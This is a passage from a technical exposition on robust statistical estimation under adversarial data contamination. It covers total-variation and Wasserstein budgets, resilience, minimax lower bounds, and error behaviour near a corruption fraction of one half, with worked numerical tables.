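Corruption adds much less error when estimating the whole density. For densities on the interval from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues find that the squared total variation error has the same clean rate but a corruption term of only ε². The table compares the two problems for β = 2 and n = 100,000, where the clean term is 0.0001 for both.

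| ε | Bad readings | Corruption term, one point | Corruption term, whole density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |

The estimate at a point tolerates about 100 bad readings, and the estimate of the whole density tolerates about 1,000. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) also obtains a corruption term of ε² for a regression curve when the loss is squared error over the whole curve.

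A local quantity is fragile because only nearby readings carry information about it, and the adversary can put all its bad readings there. The usual estimator counts the readings in a window of width h around the point and divides by nh. If the density is about 1 and the window is 0.1 wide, some 10,000 of the 100,000 readings fall inside. An adversary with 100 bad readings can place them all in the window, where they make up 1% of the count instead of 0.1%. In general the window magnifies the corrupted fraction from ε to ε/h. Liu and Gao bound the squared error by the largest of three terms, up to constants:

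1/(nh), h^(2β) and ε²/h²

The first term comes from chance, the second from the density's variation across the window, and the third from the adversary. Without corruption, the best width is n^(−1/5) = 0.1. At ε = 0.01, keeping that width makes the adversarial term 0.01. Widening the window to ε^(1/3), about 0.215, gives each corrupted observation less weight and reduces that term to 0.0022.

A calculation of the modulus shows that no other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose two clean densities differ by a bump of width h at the point, with a dip beside it so that both still integrate to 1. Smoothness β limits the bump's height to about h^β, so its area is about h^(β+1). The adversary can hide the bump if its area is at most about ε, which allows a width of ε^(1/(β+1)) and a height of ε^(β/(β+1)). Squaring the height gives the corruption term. For β = 2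 and ε = 0.001, the bump is 0.1 wide and 0.01 high. Total variation distance depends on its area, 0.001, while the loss at the point depends on its height, which is ten times as large. Smoother densities allow only lower bumps at a given small width, and as β grows the corruption term approaches ε².

Chen and colleagues give a related example of estimating a curve from observations with random noise, where the loss is the largest error at any point on the curve. The corruption term in the squared error is ε^(4β/(2β+1)), again the squared modulus. The estimator that attains it does not come from pairwise tests, and they left open how to build estimators for such losses in general.

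The adversary's advantage depends on being able to pile up its readings. If the contaminating distribution must itself have a smooth density, Liu and Gao show that corruption adds at most ε² to the order of the squared error. One might expect no cost at all if that density is zero at the point of interest. But the analyst needs readings from the surrounding window, which may still be contaminated, and a term of order

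n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)) ε^(2/(2γ+1))

remains, where γ is the smoothness of the contamination. With β = 2, γ = 1 and n = 100,000, this term reaches the clean rate at ε = 0.1, which is a hundred times the threshold for arbitrary contamination. The best window is now narrower than the classical one, because a narrow window lets in less of the surrounding contamination.

This term depends on both n and ε, so it is neither a clean risk nor a modulus. To prove that it is unavoidable, Liu and Gao construct two contaminated densities that differ slightly, but not enough to be distinguished with n observations.

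### Lower bounds from shifted hypotheses

The same idea extends the standard lower-bound methods of statistics to any kind of shift. One chooses clean distributions whose properties are far apart and lets the adversary shift them until the sampling distributions are close. The distance between the clean properties determines the loss, and how well one can distinguish the cases from the data depends on how far apart the sampling distributions are.

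*Le Cam's method* uses two clean distributions P₁ and P₂ whose properties differ by 2s. The adversary shifts them to Q₁ and Q₂. Let TVₙ be the total variation distance between n samples from Q₁ and n samples from Q₂. By the definition of total variation, we can pair the two samples so that they are identical with probability 1 − TVₙ. When they are identical, the average of the estimator's two squared errors is at least s², as with the bent coin. Therefore

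minimax risk ≥ s²(1 − TVₙ)

If the adversary does nothing, this is the textbook bound for clean data. If the adversary makes Q₁ and Q₂ identical, then TVₙ = 0 and this reduces to the modulus bound.

Settings in between can give a larger lower bound than either extreme. For the bent coin with ε = 0.05 and 100 tosses, the modulus bound is 0.0025 and the clean minimax risk is about 0.0021. Suppose the two clean coins land heads with probability 0.433 and 0.567, and the adversary bends them to 0.483 and 0.517. The bent coins still differ, but by Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on total variation distance, TVₙ is at most about 0.33. With s = 0.067, the minimax risk is therefore at least 0.0030. It is also at most 0.0050, because the fraction of heads has risk at most 0.0050.

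Two hypotheses are not enough in many dimensions. They test the analyst's knowledge of a single direction, so on clean Gaussian data they give a bound of order 1/n instead of d/n. *Assouad's method* places the possible means at the 2^d corners of a cube, where each coordinate is either δ or −δ. The analyst in effect has to guess d separate signs, and the squared errors add up. The adversary moves the whole Gaussian from its corner towards the centre by some distance r, which makes the signs harder to read. Applying the two-point bound to each coordinate and choosing δ suitably gives

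minimax risk ≥ ½(r + ½√(d/n))²

This bound includes both the adversary's contribution and the sampling error. A total variation adversary with ε = 0.05 can move a Gaussian by r = 0.125, because two normal curves that far apart have a total variation distance of 0.05. A Wasserstein adversary can move it by its whole budget, r = ρ. For d = 100, n = 10,000 and the total variation budget ε = 0.05, the minimax risk is at least 0.015. Without corruption, it is 0.01, so corruption that leaves the risk's order of magnitude unchanged can still raise it by half or more.

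*Fano's method* suits problems that do not split into separate coordinates, such as a mean that is known to have few nonzero entries. It uses M clean distributions whose properties are all at least 2s apart. The difficulty of telling the shifted versions apart is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up over independent samples. If the divergence between any two of the n-sample distributions is at most K, every method of picking the true one fails with probability at least

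1 − (K + log 2)/log M

and the minimax risk is at least s² times this probability. The adversary lowers K by drawing the M distributions towards a common centre, as it did with the corners of the cube.

Peng and Neykov combine Fano's and Le Cam's methods to obtain their two terms. For the sampling term, they first prove that an adversary who sees the data and may replace k of the n samples can make the average risk, under any prior on a finite set of means, at least half of what it would be with n − 2k clean samples. They then apply Fano's method to the clean problem, with as many well-separated means as the constraint allows. If the adversary replaces 2,000 of 10,000 samples, the bound uses 6,000 clean samples, which changes the sampling term only by a constant factor. For the corruption term, they use Le Cam's method with two Gaussians that the adversary can make hard to tell apart.

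## How does the error grow with the fraction of samples an adversary can replace?

For a Gaussian mean, the corruption term in the squared error is ε², so the error from corruption grows in proportion to the budget, at least while the budget is small. This depends on the Gaussian assumption. With no assumption about the clean distribution, even a tiny budget makes the error in a mean unlimited, because a few readings may lie arbitrarily far out and the analyst cannot tell whether they are genuine, as in the earlier example with readings of 1 and 1,901.

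The simplest remedy is to limit how far apart the clean points can be. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) note that if all clean points lie within a distance L of each other, discarding points that are far from most of the others keeps the error to order εL. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions because L can be large. For example, the corners of a unit cube are up to √d apart, which is 100 at d = 10,000.

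### Resilience

Steinhardt and colleagues propose a condition on the mean alone. A distribution is *resilient* if its mean moves little when we delete any part with total probability at most η and rescale the rest so that its probabilities add up to 1. The furthest the mean can move is r(η). For a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the worst deletion removes one tail, and r(0.01) = 0.027.

The definition mentions only deletions, although an adversary can also add outliers. It is still enough to bound the error, because any two distributions that are close in total variation have a common part. Let P₁ and P₂ be two clean distributions at total variation distance t. At each point, take the smaller of their two densities. The result has total mass 1 − t, and rescaling it gives a distribution that one can reach from P₁ by deleting a fraction t, and equally from P₂. Its mean is within r(t)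 of the mean of P₁ and within r(t) of the mean of P₂. The two clean means are therefore at most 2r(t) apart. Zhu and colleagues call the common part a midpoint and state the result as a bound on the modulus of continuity:

m(2ε) ≤ 2r(2ε)

The minimum distance estimator therefore has error at most 2r(2ε) with unlimited data. For a one-dimensional mean, an analyst who knows ε can halve this bound to r(2ε). For the bell curve at ε = 0.05, r(2ε) is 0.195 and the limiting error is 0.126, so the bound is loose, but not by much.

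The same reasoning gives an explicit rule for a finite dataset. Suppose an adversary added 50 of the 1,000 points. The analyst searches for any 950 points that are resilient as a set and reports their mean. The chosen set may include some bad points, but it shares at least 900 points with the clean set, because each set leaves out only 50. Those 900 points are all but 5.3% of either set, so their mean is within r(0.053) of both the clean mean and the reported one. In general, the error is at most 2r(ε/(1 − ε)). The search takes exponential time, so the rule shows what error is achievable but is not a practical method.

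### What the tails allow

Resilience depends on how far a small fraction of the clean samples can lie from the mean. If the top η fraction of the distribution averages T above the mean, deleting it lowers the mean by ηT/(1 − η). In several dimensions, the same formula applies along each direction, and the resilience r(η) is the largest shift over all of them. It need not grow with the dimension d, since a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction has the same r(η) in 10,000 dimensions as in one.

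Suppose that the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, an assumption known as bounded covariance. A top fraction η that averages T above the mean, together with the rest of the distribution, contributes at least ηT²/(1 − η) to the variance. Hence T is at most √((1 − η)/η), and

r(η) ≤ √(η/(1 − η))

The error is at most of order √ε, and no estimator can improve on that order. Suppose the clean readings are either always 0, or 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The second distribution has mean √ε and variance 1 − ε, so both satisfy the assumption that the variance is at most 1. The adversary can replace the nonzero readings with zeros, and then any estimate is off by at least √ε/2 in one of the two cases. For example, at ε = 0.01, 1% of the clean readings may equal 10, and an analyst who sees only zeros cannot rule out a mean of 0.1. A Huber adversary can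 also make the two distributions indistinguishable, because their total variation distance is ε, which is below the limit of ε/(1 − ε) for such an adversary.

A symmetric version of this example gives the exact limiting error in one dimension. Clean readings equal a with probability 2ε in the first case and −a with probability 2ε in the second, and are otherwise 0. Setting a = 1/√(2ε(1 − 2ε)) makes the variance 1. In either case, the adversary can replace a fraction ε of the samples so that a and −a each have probability ε, which makes the two cases indistinguishable. The clean means are ±√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)), so any estimate is off by at least √(2ε/(1 − 2ε)) in at least one case. This lower bound equals the upper bound r(2ε).

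Stronger assumptions restrict how far out the ε fraction can lie:

- If the average k-th power of the distance from the mean is bounded in every direction, an ε fraction of the readings can lie at a distance of about ε^(−1/k). Its effect on the mean is ε times that distance, or ε^(1−1/k).
- *Sub-Gaussian* distributions have tails that fall off at least as fast as those of a normal curve. An ε fraction can lie at about √(log(1/ε)), which gives an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)). Knowing that the covariance matrix is the identity does not improve this order.
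- For a Gaussian with known covariance, the analyst knows the whole shape of the curve, and the error is of order ε.

Diakonikolas and Kane explain why these orders are all optimal up to constant factors. The next table compares them at ε = 0.01. The last column gives the limiting error in one dimension, including constants, where the fourth moment is at most 3, its value for a normal distribution with variance 1. The sub-Gaussian entry is an upper bound from r(2ε).

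| Assumption | Distance at which 1% of readings can lie | Order of the error | Value of that order | Limiting error, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | fixed by the curve | ε | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | about 2.1 | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 | at most 0.057 |
| Bounded fourth moment | about 3.2 | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| Bounded covariance | about 10 | √ε | 0.100 | 0.143 |

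The growth rate also determines how much cleaner data reduces the error. Cutting the fraction of samples the adversary can replace from 1% to 0.1% divides the error by 10 for Gaussian data, but by only about 3.2 when the data is assumed only to have bounded covariance.

The estimator has to suit the assumption too. The median works for a Gaussian because a Gaussian is symmetric, but for a skewed distribution it misses the mean even on uncorrupted data. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has a median of 0.69. The *trimmed mean*, which drops a small share of the largest and smallest samples and averages the rest, gives 0.963 on the same distribution if it drops 1% at each end. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a trimmed mean attains the optimal order in one dimension for both the sub-Gaussian and the bounded-covariance class. In d dimensions, one can estimate the mean along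 2^(O(d)) directions and then look for a point that agrees with all of the estimates.

### What knowing the noise is worth

The extra logarithm in the sub-Gaussian case comes from not knowing the exact shape of the distribution. *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (Prasadan and Neykov, 2024) shows that if the analyst knows only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, the corruption term in the squared error is of order σ²ε² log(1/ε). If the analyst knows the noise distribution exactly, or knows that it is symmetric, the term falls to order σ²ε², as for a Gaussian.

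Knowing the distribution reduces the error because the two candidates that the adversary wants to confuse must then be copies of a single curve, a distance δ apart. If the noise has standard deviation at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality puts at least 75% of it within 2 of its mean, so two copies that are 4 apart have a total variation distance of at least 1/2. Moving from one of these copies to the other takes about 4/δ steps of length δ. Each step has the same total variation distance, and by the triangle inequality these distances add up to at least 1/2, so each is at least about δ/8. The adversary can hide a shift only if its total variation distance is at most 2ε, which limits δ to about 16ε.

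This argument uses only the variance. Even heavy-tailed noise gives a limiting error of order ε if the analyst knows its distribution. The adversary gains an advantage in the bounded-covariance example because the analyst can't tell whether a reading of 10 is a rare clean value or a planted one.

### From distributions to samples

Projecting a finite sample onto the clean class is difficult under total variation distance, because the distance between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is 1. The sampled points have probability zero under the distribution. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare distributions only by the probabilities they assign to each side of a plane, and take the largest difference over all planes. Under this distance, a sample of size n is typically within order √(d/n) of the distribution that produced it.

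Two distributions that are close in this weaker sense may have no common part, so the midpoint argument needs a replacement. Consider two distributions on a line whose probabilities above any threshold differ by at most t, and suppose that P₁ has the larger mean. Delete the top t of P₁ and the bottom t of P₂. The remainder of P₁ now has a mean no larger than that of the remainder of P₂. Resilience says that each deletion moved its mean by at most r(t), so the original means were at most 2r(t) apart. In d dimensions, one applies this along the direction that joins the two means. The resulting error bound is 2r(t) with

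t = 2ε + 2C√((d + 1 + log(1/τ))/n)

where C is a constant and τ is the probability that the bound fails. Sampling error thus acts like an increase in the adversary's budget.

For heavy-tailed data this bound is loose. Under bounded covariance r(t) is about √t, so the sampling part of the error is of order (d/n)^(1/4). With d = 100 and n = 10,000 that is 0.32, while the sample mean of clean data has an error of about 0.1. A second method from Zhu and colleagues avoids most of this loss by projecting onto a class large enough to contain the clean sample itself. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, list the errors that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee when an ε fraction of the points is arbitrary. Apart from a term √(log(1/τ)/n) for the failure probability, they are of order

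- ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(d/n) for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance,
- ε^(1−1/k) + √(d log d/n) for identity covariance and bounded k-th moments,
- √ε + √(d log d/n) for bounded covariance.

These are optimal except possibly for the factor √(log d).

Under weak assumptions, more data therefore stops helping at a much smaller sample size. Ignoring logarithms, the two terms are equal at n = d/ε under bounded covariance and at n = d/ε² for Gaussian data. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and one million samples.

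### Resilience for other losses

The midpoint argument for means relies on the triangle inequality, which many losses lack. Zhu and colleagues replace it with two conditions, which together define *generalised resilience*. Let a remainder of P be any distribution left after deleting at most a fraction η of P and rescaling. For a given loss and two numbers a and b, the conditions are:

1. The best answer for P has a loss of at most a on every remainder of P.
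2. Any answer with a loss of at most a on some remainder of P has a loss of at most b on P.

Suppose two distributions P₁ and P₂ satisfy both conditions and are within total variation distance η, so they have a common remainder. The first condition implies that the best answer for P₁ has a loss of at most a on that remainder, and the second then implies that it has a loss of at most b on P₂. The modulus is therefore at most b whenever 2ε ≤ η. For the mean, taking a = r(η) and b = 2r(η) recovers the earlier result.

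Linear regression gives an example of what the second condition rules out. The analyst predicts a response Y from d predictors X using a set of coefficients, and the loss is the excess prediction error, which is the average squared error on clean data minus that of the best possible coefficients. Suppose one predictor equals 1 for 1% of customers and 0 for everyone else, and an adversary removes that 1%. Every value of that predictor's coefficient then fits the remaining data equally well, but most values fit the clean data badly. Since the coefficient could be any number, the excess error has no limit, even when the responses have no noise and even though the predictor is bounded, and hence sub-Gaussian.

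Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing fourth and second moments. They require that for every combination v·X of the predictors,

average of (v·X)⁴ ≤ κ⁴ × (average of (v·X)²)²

The ratio of the two sides without κ⁴ is 3 for a normal variable with mean zero and 100 for the rare predictor. If the residuals also have a fourth moment of at most σ⁴, a minimum distance estimator has an excess prediction error of order

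σ²κ²(ε + √(d/n))

with high probability, provided that ε and d/n are small enough relative to κ. Earlier work by Klivans and colleagues had obtained √ε under the same assumptions. At ε = 0.01 the improvement is from 0.1 to 0.01, in units of σ² and up to constants. With k bounded moments the corruption term becomes ε^(2−4/k), and if the residuals are independent of the predictors it becomes ε^(2−2/k). For k = 4 the latter is ε^(3/2), or 0.001. Gaussian predictors and noise allow ε², or 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the error guaranteed under the fourth-moment conditions alone.

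### Budgets close to one half

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the largest fraction of corruption it tolerates before its error becomes unbounded. The sample mean has a breakdown point of 0, the one-dimensional median has a breakdown point of 1/2, and no estimator of an unrestricted mean can exceed 1/2. Two estimators with the same breakdown point may have very different errors at smaller fractions of corruption, and so may two classes of clean distributions. The table gives the limiting error in one dimension for the classes where the arguments above determine it exactly.

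| Budget ε | Gaussian, variance 1 | Fourth moment at most 3 | Variance at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.49 | 2.33 | 3.50 | 7.00 |
| 0.499 | 3.09 | 6.22 | 22.3 |

Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, show that polynomial-time algorithms can match the growth in the last two columns in any number of dimensions, under a technical condition on the higher moments. Their errors are of order √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) for bounded covariance and ε^(1−1/k)/(1 − 2ε)^(1/k) for k bounded moments. Here 1 − 2ε is the smallest possible overlap between two clean distributions that the adversary can make look alike. When ε is near 1/2, this overlap is only a small part of each distribution. A small part of a heavy-tailed distribution can lie far from its mean, so the two means can be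 far apart.

For Gaussian data, Prasadan and Neykov had found the minimax risk for budgets below 1/2 − κ, where κ is any fixed positive gap (unrelated to the κ in regression). Their constants depend on the gap, so the result does not describe the approach to 1/2. Peng and Neykov extended it in October 2026 to every ε below 1/2. Their adversary sees n samples and replaces k of them, with ε = k/n. If the mean is unrestricted, the minimax squared error is of order

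max( σ²d/(n(1 − 2ε)), σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)) )

For budgets well below 1/2 and σ = 1, this reduces to the familiar max(d/n, ε²). The first term of the full expression is the risk of the sample mean with n(1 − 2ε) = n − 2k clean samples. If 4,900 of 10,000 samples are corrupt, the sampling error is about the same as with 200 clean samples, even though 5,100 are clean.

The proof of the lower bound shows how the adversary cancels out the other 4,900 clean samples. The adversary leaves n − 2k samples alone and draws a decoy mean from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible mean is given those samples. It then sorts the remaining 2k samples into pairs and replaces one sample in each pair, picked at random, with a draw from a Gaussian centred at the decoy. Each pair now contains one genuine and one fake sample in random order. Given the untouched samples, the true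 mean and the decoy have the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing that the analyst can observe. The analyst may be able to work out both means from the pairs, but can't tell which is genuine. Any estimate is therefore as far from the true mean, on average, as from the decoy, so its average risk is at least half the best possible with n − 2k clean samples.

The estimator behind the upper bound chooses between two candidate means by majority vote, with each sample voting for the nearer candidate. If the true mean is one of the candidates and the other is 2hσ away, a clean sample votes correctly with probability Φ(h). The adversary can reverse a fraction ε of the votes, so the correct candidate is guaranteed to win only if more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the clean votes are correct. At ε = 0.49, more than 99% must be correct, which requires h to exceed 2.33.

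Because the tail of a normal curve shrinks like e^(−h²/2), the necessary h² grows only like 2 log(1/(1 − 2ε)), which is why the second term contains a logarithm. In one dimension the squared limiting error is 5.4σ² at ε = 0.49, 9.5σ² at 0.499 and 13.8σ² at 0.4999, so each tenfold reduction in the distance from ε to 1/2 adds a little over 4σ².

The vote also explains the effective sample size. With 4,900 corrupt samples out of 10,000, n − 2k is 200, and the adversary wins if as few as half that number, 100 clean samples, vote wrongly. Once the candidates are far enough apart, the chance of 100 wrong votes falls with their distance at the rate expected from a number of clean samples proportional to n − 2k.

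The table shows the two terms for d = 100, n = 10,000 and σ = 1.

| Corrupt samples k | Effective samples n − 2k | Sampling term | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| 4,900 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 4,990 | 20 | 5 | 1.80 |
| 4,999 | 2 | 50 | 2.38 |

The corruption term dominates over most of the range. Very close to ε = 1/2, the sampling term dominates again, because 1/(1 − 2ε) grows much faster than its logarithm. The entries omit constant factors, which matter here. At k = 4,900 the corruption term is 1.18, but the exact squared limiting error is 5.4.

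An adversary who can only shift the means of the corrupt readings does less damage when the corrupt fraction is near 1/2. Prasadan and Neykov discuss a complication in Huber's model, where the number of corrupt samples is random and can exceed half by chance. For n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the probability of 50 or more corrupt samples is below 10⁻³⁷. But if the mean may lie anywhere, the adversary can place its outliers so far away that even this probability makes the expected squared error unbounded. Under Huber contamination, rates such as max(d/n, ε²) for an unrestricted mean therefore hold with high probability but not in expectation.

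### Means that are sparse or bounded

Prior knowledge about the mean changes the sampling term. Prasadan and Neykov allow any *star-shaped* set of possible means, which is a set with a centre from which the straight line to every other member stays inside the set. Vectors with at most s nonzero coordinates form such a set, with its centre at zero. For a distance u, count how many possible means, spaced a fixed fraction of u apart, fit within u of a single point of the set. Let N(u) be the largest such count. The sampling term is u² for the largest u that satisfies

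(n − 2k)u²/σ² ≤ log N(u)

If the mean is unrestricted, log N(u) is proportional to d at every distance, which gives σ²d/(n − 2k). If at most s coordinates are nonzero, log N(u) is of order s log(ed/s), and the sampling term for sparse means from the previous section is likewise divided by 1 − 2ε:

σ²s log(ed/s)/(n(1 − 2ε))

The corruption term again does not change. In the example above with s = 5, the sampling term at k = 4,900 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the order of the risk stays the same because the corruption term is 1.18. At k = 4,990, the sampling term falls from 5 to 1, so the larger of the two terms falls from 5 to 1.8, which is the corruption term.

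When the mean lies in a ball of radius R, the analyst can always answer with the centre, so the risk never exceeds R². When the replaced fraction is near 1/2, this answer is the best option up to a constant factor, as is already the case at k = 4,900 for R = σ = 1. Limiting the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates reduces the sampling term more than the ball does. If that sum is at most 1, the term at k = 4,900 is about 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the ball. Under this limit, the term grows roughly like 1/√(n − 2k) as the effective sample shrinks, as long as n − 2k is below d².

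### Why no single answer works at one half

At ε = 1/2, the adversary can replace half of the sample with a copy of the other half, shifted by any distance. Steinhardt and colleagues use this example to show that resilience cannot help, since both halves are equally resilient. The analyst sees two identical clusters and cannot tell which is genuine. Any estimate is at least half the shift away from one of the two centres, so the error is unbounded unless the analyst knows in advance that the mean lies in a bounded set.

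The analyst can still report a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the clean mean. This is called list-decodable estimation. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that if a fraction α of the points is genuine and resilient, the data can be covered by about 2/α groups of points so that the mean of a randomly chosen group is close to the clean mean with probability at least α/2.

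## What if the adversary can move every sample a little?

An adversary who replaces 5% of the samples leaves the other 95% intact. A scale that reads 0.1 kg heavy, however, makes every recorded weight slightly wrong. A Wasserstein budget ρ suits such errors because it limits how far the readings move.

Chao and Dobriban found the exact minimax risk for estimating a mean under this kind of budget. The results below come from the 2023 version of their paper unless a later version is mentioned. The clean data are n independent draws from a distribution P in d dimensions with unknown mean θ. The analyst knows only that the variances of the d coordinates add up to at most dσ². The loss is the squared length of the error. The budget ρ is measured in Wasserstein distance of order 2, so it limits the root-mean-square distance that a sample moves. When ρ = 0, the sample mean is minimax and its risk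 is dσ²/n.

### Three adversaries with the same budget

The damage an adversary can do with a budget of ρ depends on what it knows when it moves a sample. Chao and Dobriban distinguish three cases.

- A *common shift* adds the same vector, of length at most ρ, to every sample. The badly calibrated scale is an example.
- With *independent shifts*, the adversary draws every corrupted sample independently from a distribution Q within ρ of P. The move of a reading may depend on that reading but not on the others. This is the oblivious adversary of the earlier sections.
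- With *coordinated shifts*, the adversary may look at the whole clean sample before moving anything. Each reading's root-mean-square move, averaged over all the samples that chance could have produced, must still be at most ρ. This makes it one kind of adaptive adversary.

A common shift is a special case of independent shifts, and independent shifts are a special case of coordinated ones, so the risk can only rise from one to the next. The exact minimax risks are

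common: ρ² + dσ²/n

independent: (ρ + σ√d)²/n if ρ ≤ σ√d/(n − 1), and ρ² + dσ²/(n − 1) otherwise

coordinated: (ρ + σ√(d/n))²

where the independent case needs at least two samples. The sample mean attains all three at every ρ, so the analyst can use it without knowing which adversary is at work. The table gives the risks for 100 readings in one dimension with σ = 1, where the clean risk is 0.01.

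| Budget ρ | Common | Independent | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01000 | 0.01002 | 0.01020 |
| 0.01 | 0.01010 | 0.01020 | 0.01210 |
| 0.1 | 0.02000 | 0.02010 | 0.04000 |
| 1 | 1.0100 | 1.0101 | 1.2100 |

The ratio of the coordinated risk to the common risk is largest at ρ = 0.1, where the budget equals the standard deviation of the sample mean. Seeing the sample then lets the adversary double the risk. For very small budgets the two risks are close, but they grow differently. A common shift adds ρ² to the risk. A coordinated shift also adds 2ρσ√(d/n), which is proportional to ρ and therefore much larger than ρ² when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.001 the common shift raises the risk by 0.01% and the coordinated shift by 2%.

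The dimension affects only the sampling error, so the limiting error is ρ in any number of dimensions. But ρ is the length of the whole move, so for an adversary who can change each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01, ρ = 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

### The worst coordinated shift

Write X̄ for the mean of the clean sample and X̄′ for the mean of the corrupted one. The analyst's error X̄′ − θ is the sum of X̄′ − X̄, which the adversary causes, and X̄ − θ, which comes from chance. Root-mean-square lengths obey the triangle inequality, so

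RMS(X̄′ − θ) ≤ RMS(X̄′ − X̄) + RMS(X̄ − θ)

The last term is σ√(d/n). The term before it is at most ρ, because X̄′ − X̄ is the average of the n individual moves, and the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths. Squaring the sum gives the upper bound (ρ + σ√(d/n))².

To reach this bound, the adversary has to turn both inequalities into equalities. The averaging step loses nothing only if all the readings in a sample move by the same vector. The triangle inequality loses nothing only if that vector is a positive multiple of the error that the sample mean already has. The worst shift is therefore

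Xᵢ′ = Xᵢ + c(X̄ − θ), with c = ρ√n/(σ√d)

where the value of c makes the root-mean-square move exactly ρ. The error of the sample mean becomes (1 + c)(X̄ − θ).

In the example with ρ = 0.1, c is 1 and the adversary doubles the error. Suppose the true mean is 5. If the clean sample averages 5.08, the adversary adds 0.08 to every reading and the analyst reports 5.16. If it averages 4.95, the adversary subtracts 0.05 from every reading and the analyst reports 4.90. The root-mean-square error rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the risk from 0.01 to 0.04.

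This adversary can move the data most when the sample mean is already far from the truth by chance, because the budget limits an average over all possible samples. If no sample could move by more than 0.1, the most harmful attack on the sample mean would push every reading by 0.1 in the direction of the existing error, and the risk would be about 0.036 instead of 0.04.

So far, 0.04 is only the worst-case risk of the sample mean. Chao and Dobriban show that no other estimator can undo the adversary's strategy, even if the analyst knows it. Their proof uses a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The worst-case risk of any estimator is at least its average risk under a prior, and no estimator has a lower average risk than the posterior mean. The average risk of the posterior mean is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every estimator.

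In one dimension, let θ come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation b, and let the clean data be Gaussian. Under the worst shift, X̄′ is normally distributed around θ with standard deviation

v = (1 + c)σ/√n = ρ + σ/√n

The differences between readings are the same as in the clean sample, and for Gaussian data these carry no information about θ or about the error of the sample mean. The analyst is in the position of someone who has a single reading with standard deviation v. The average risk of the posterior mean is

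1/(1/v² + 1/b²)

For v = 0.2, this is 0.0385 at b = 1 and 0.03998 at b = 10, and it approaches v² = 0.04 as b grows, so no estimator can guarantee a risk below 0.04. In d dimensions, each coordinate contributes (1 + c)²σ²/n, and these contributions sum to the coordinated risk given above.

The analyst also cannot detect the attack, because the differences are unchanged. The corrupted sample looks just like a clean sample from a bell curve with a slightly shifted mean.

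### Shifts chosen without seeing the sample

An adversary who must fix a common shift in advance cannot match it to the error of the sample mean. If the clean data are Gaussian, that error is as likely to point against the shift as along it, so the cross term averages to zero and the total expected squared error is ρ² + dσ²/n.

The proof that no estimator does better applies to any *location family*, which is the set of all shifted copies of a single distribution. Suppose that the corrupted samples follow the copy centred at θ′. The clean mean θ could then be any point within ρ of θ′. If it is θ′ − δ, where δ has length ρ, the expected squared error of an estimator is

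(expected squared distance from θ′) + 2δ·(bias at θ′) + ρ²

where the bias at θ′ is the average estimate minus θ′. The adversary can point δ in the direction of the bias, so that the middle term is never negative. The first term is the clean risk of the estimator at θ′, and for some θ′ this is at least, or as close as one likes to, the clean minimax risk. The minimax risk under a common shift is therefore at least ρ² plus the clean minimax risk.

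Independent shifts give the adversary one more option. Let ψ be the length of the average move and s the root-mean-square variation of the moves around that average, so that ψ² + s² is at most ρ². The average move carries over in full to the sample mean. The variation does the most harm if it pushes each reading further away from θ, which stretches the whole distribution and makes the sample noisier. The risk of the sample mean is then

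ψ² + (σ√d + s)²/n

Because of the division by n, stretching is worthwhile only in small amounts. The adversary's best choice is to set s = σ√d/(n − 1) and use the rest of the budget on the average move. If the budget is smaller than that, the adversary should use all of it on stretching. These two cases give the two-part formula above.

With 100 readings in one dimension and ρ = 0.1, the adversary's best s is 1/99, which uses 1% of the squared budget. That leaves a shift of 0.0995, so the adversary is almost just adding a constant to every reading. The mean squared error is only 0.0001 higher than under a common shift. Stretching adds little because the adversary chooses each reading's move knowing that reading's deviation from θ but not the deviations of the other 99.

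For the lower bound, Chao and Dobriban again use a prior, but the adversary also chooses at random whether to shift the whole dataset up or down. An analyst who sees a corrupted mean of 5.2 then considers 5.1 and 5.3 about equally plausible as the unshifted mean. The best estimate under squared loss is therefore 5.2, the sample mean.

The 2023 paper also includes simulations with 10 readings in three dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian with variances 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Chao and Dobriban ran 5,000 trials per setting, testing the sample mean and the coordinatewise median against two common shifts and the worst independent and coordinated shifts. The simulated risks agreed with the formulas. At ρ = 0.1, where the sample mean's risk without shifts is 0.1, the formulas give 0.110 for common, 0.121 for independent and 0.173 for coordinated shifts. Because the simulations cover only two estimators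 and four shifts, they can confirm the sample mean's risk under the known worst shifts, but only the proofs establish that it is optimal.

### Why the mean works here and fails against replaced samples

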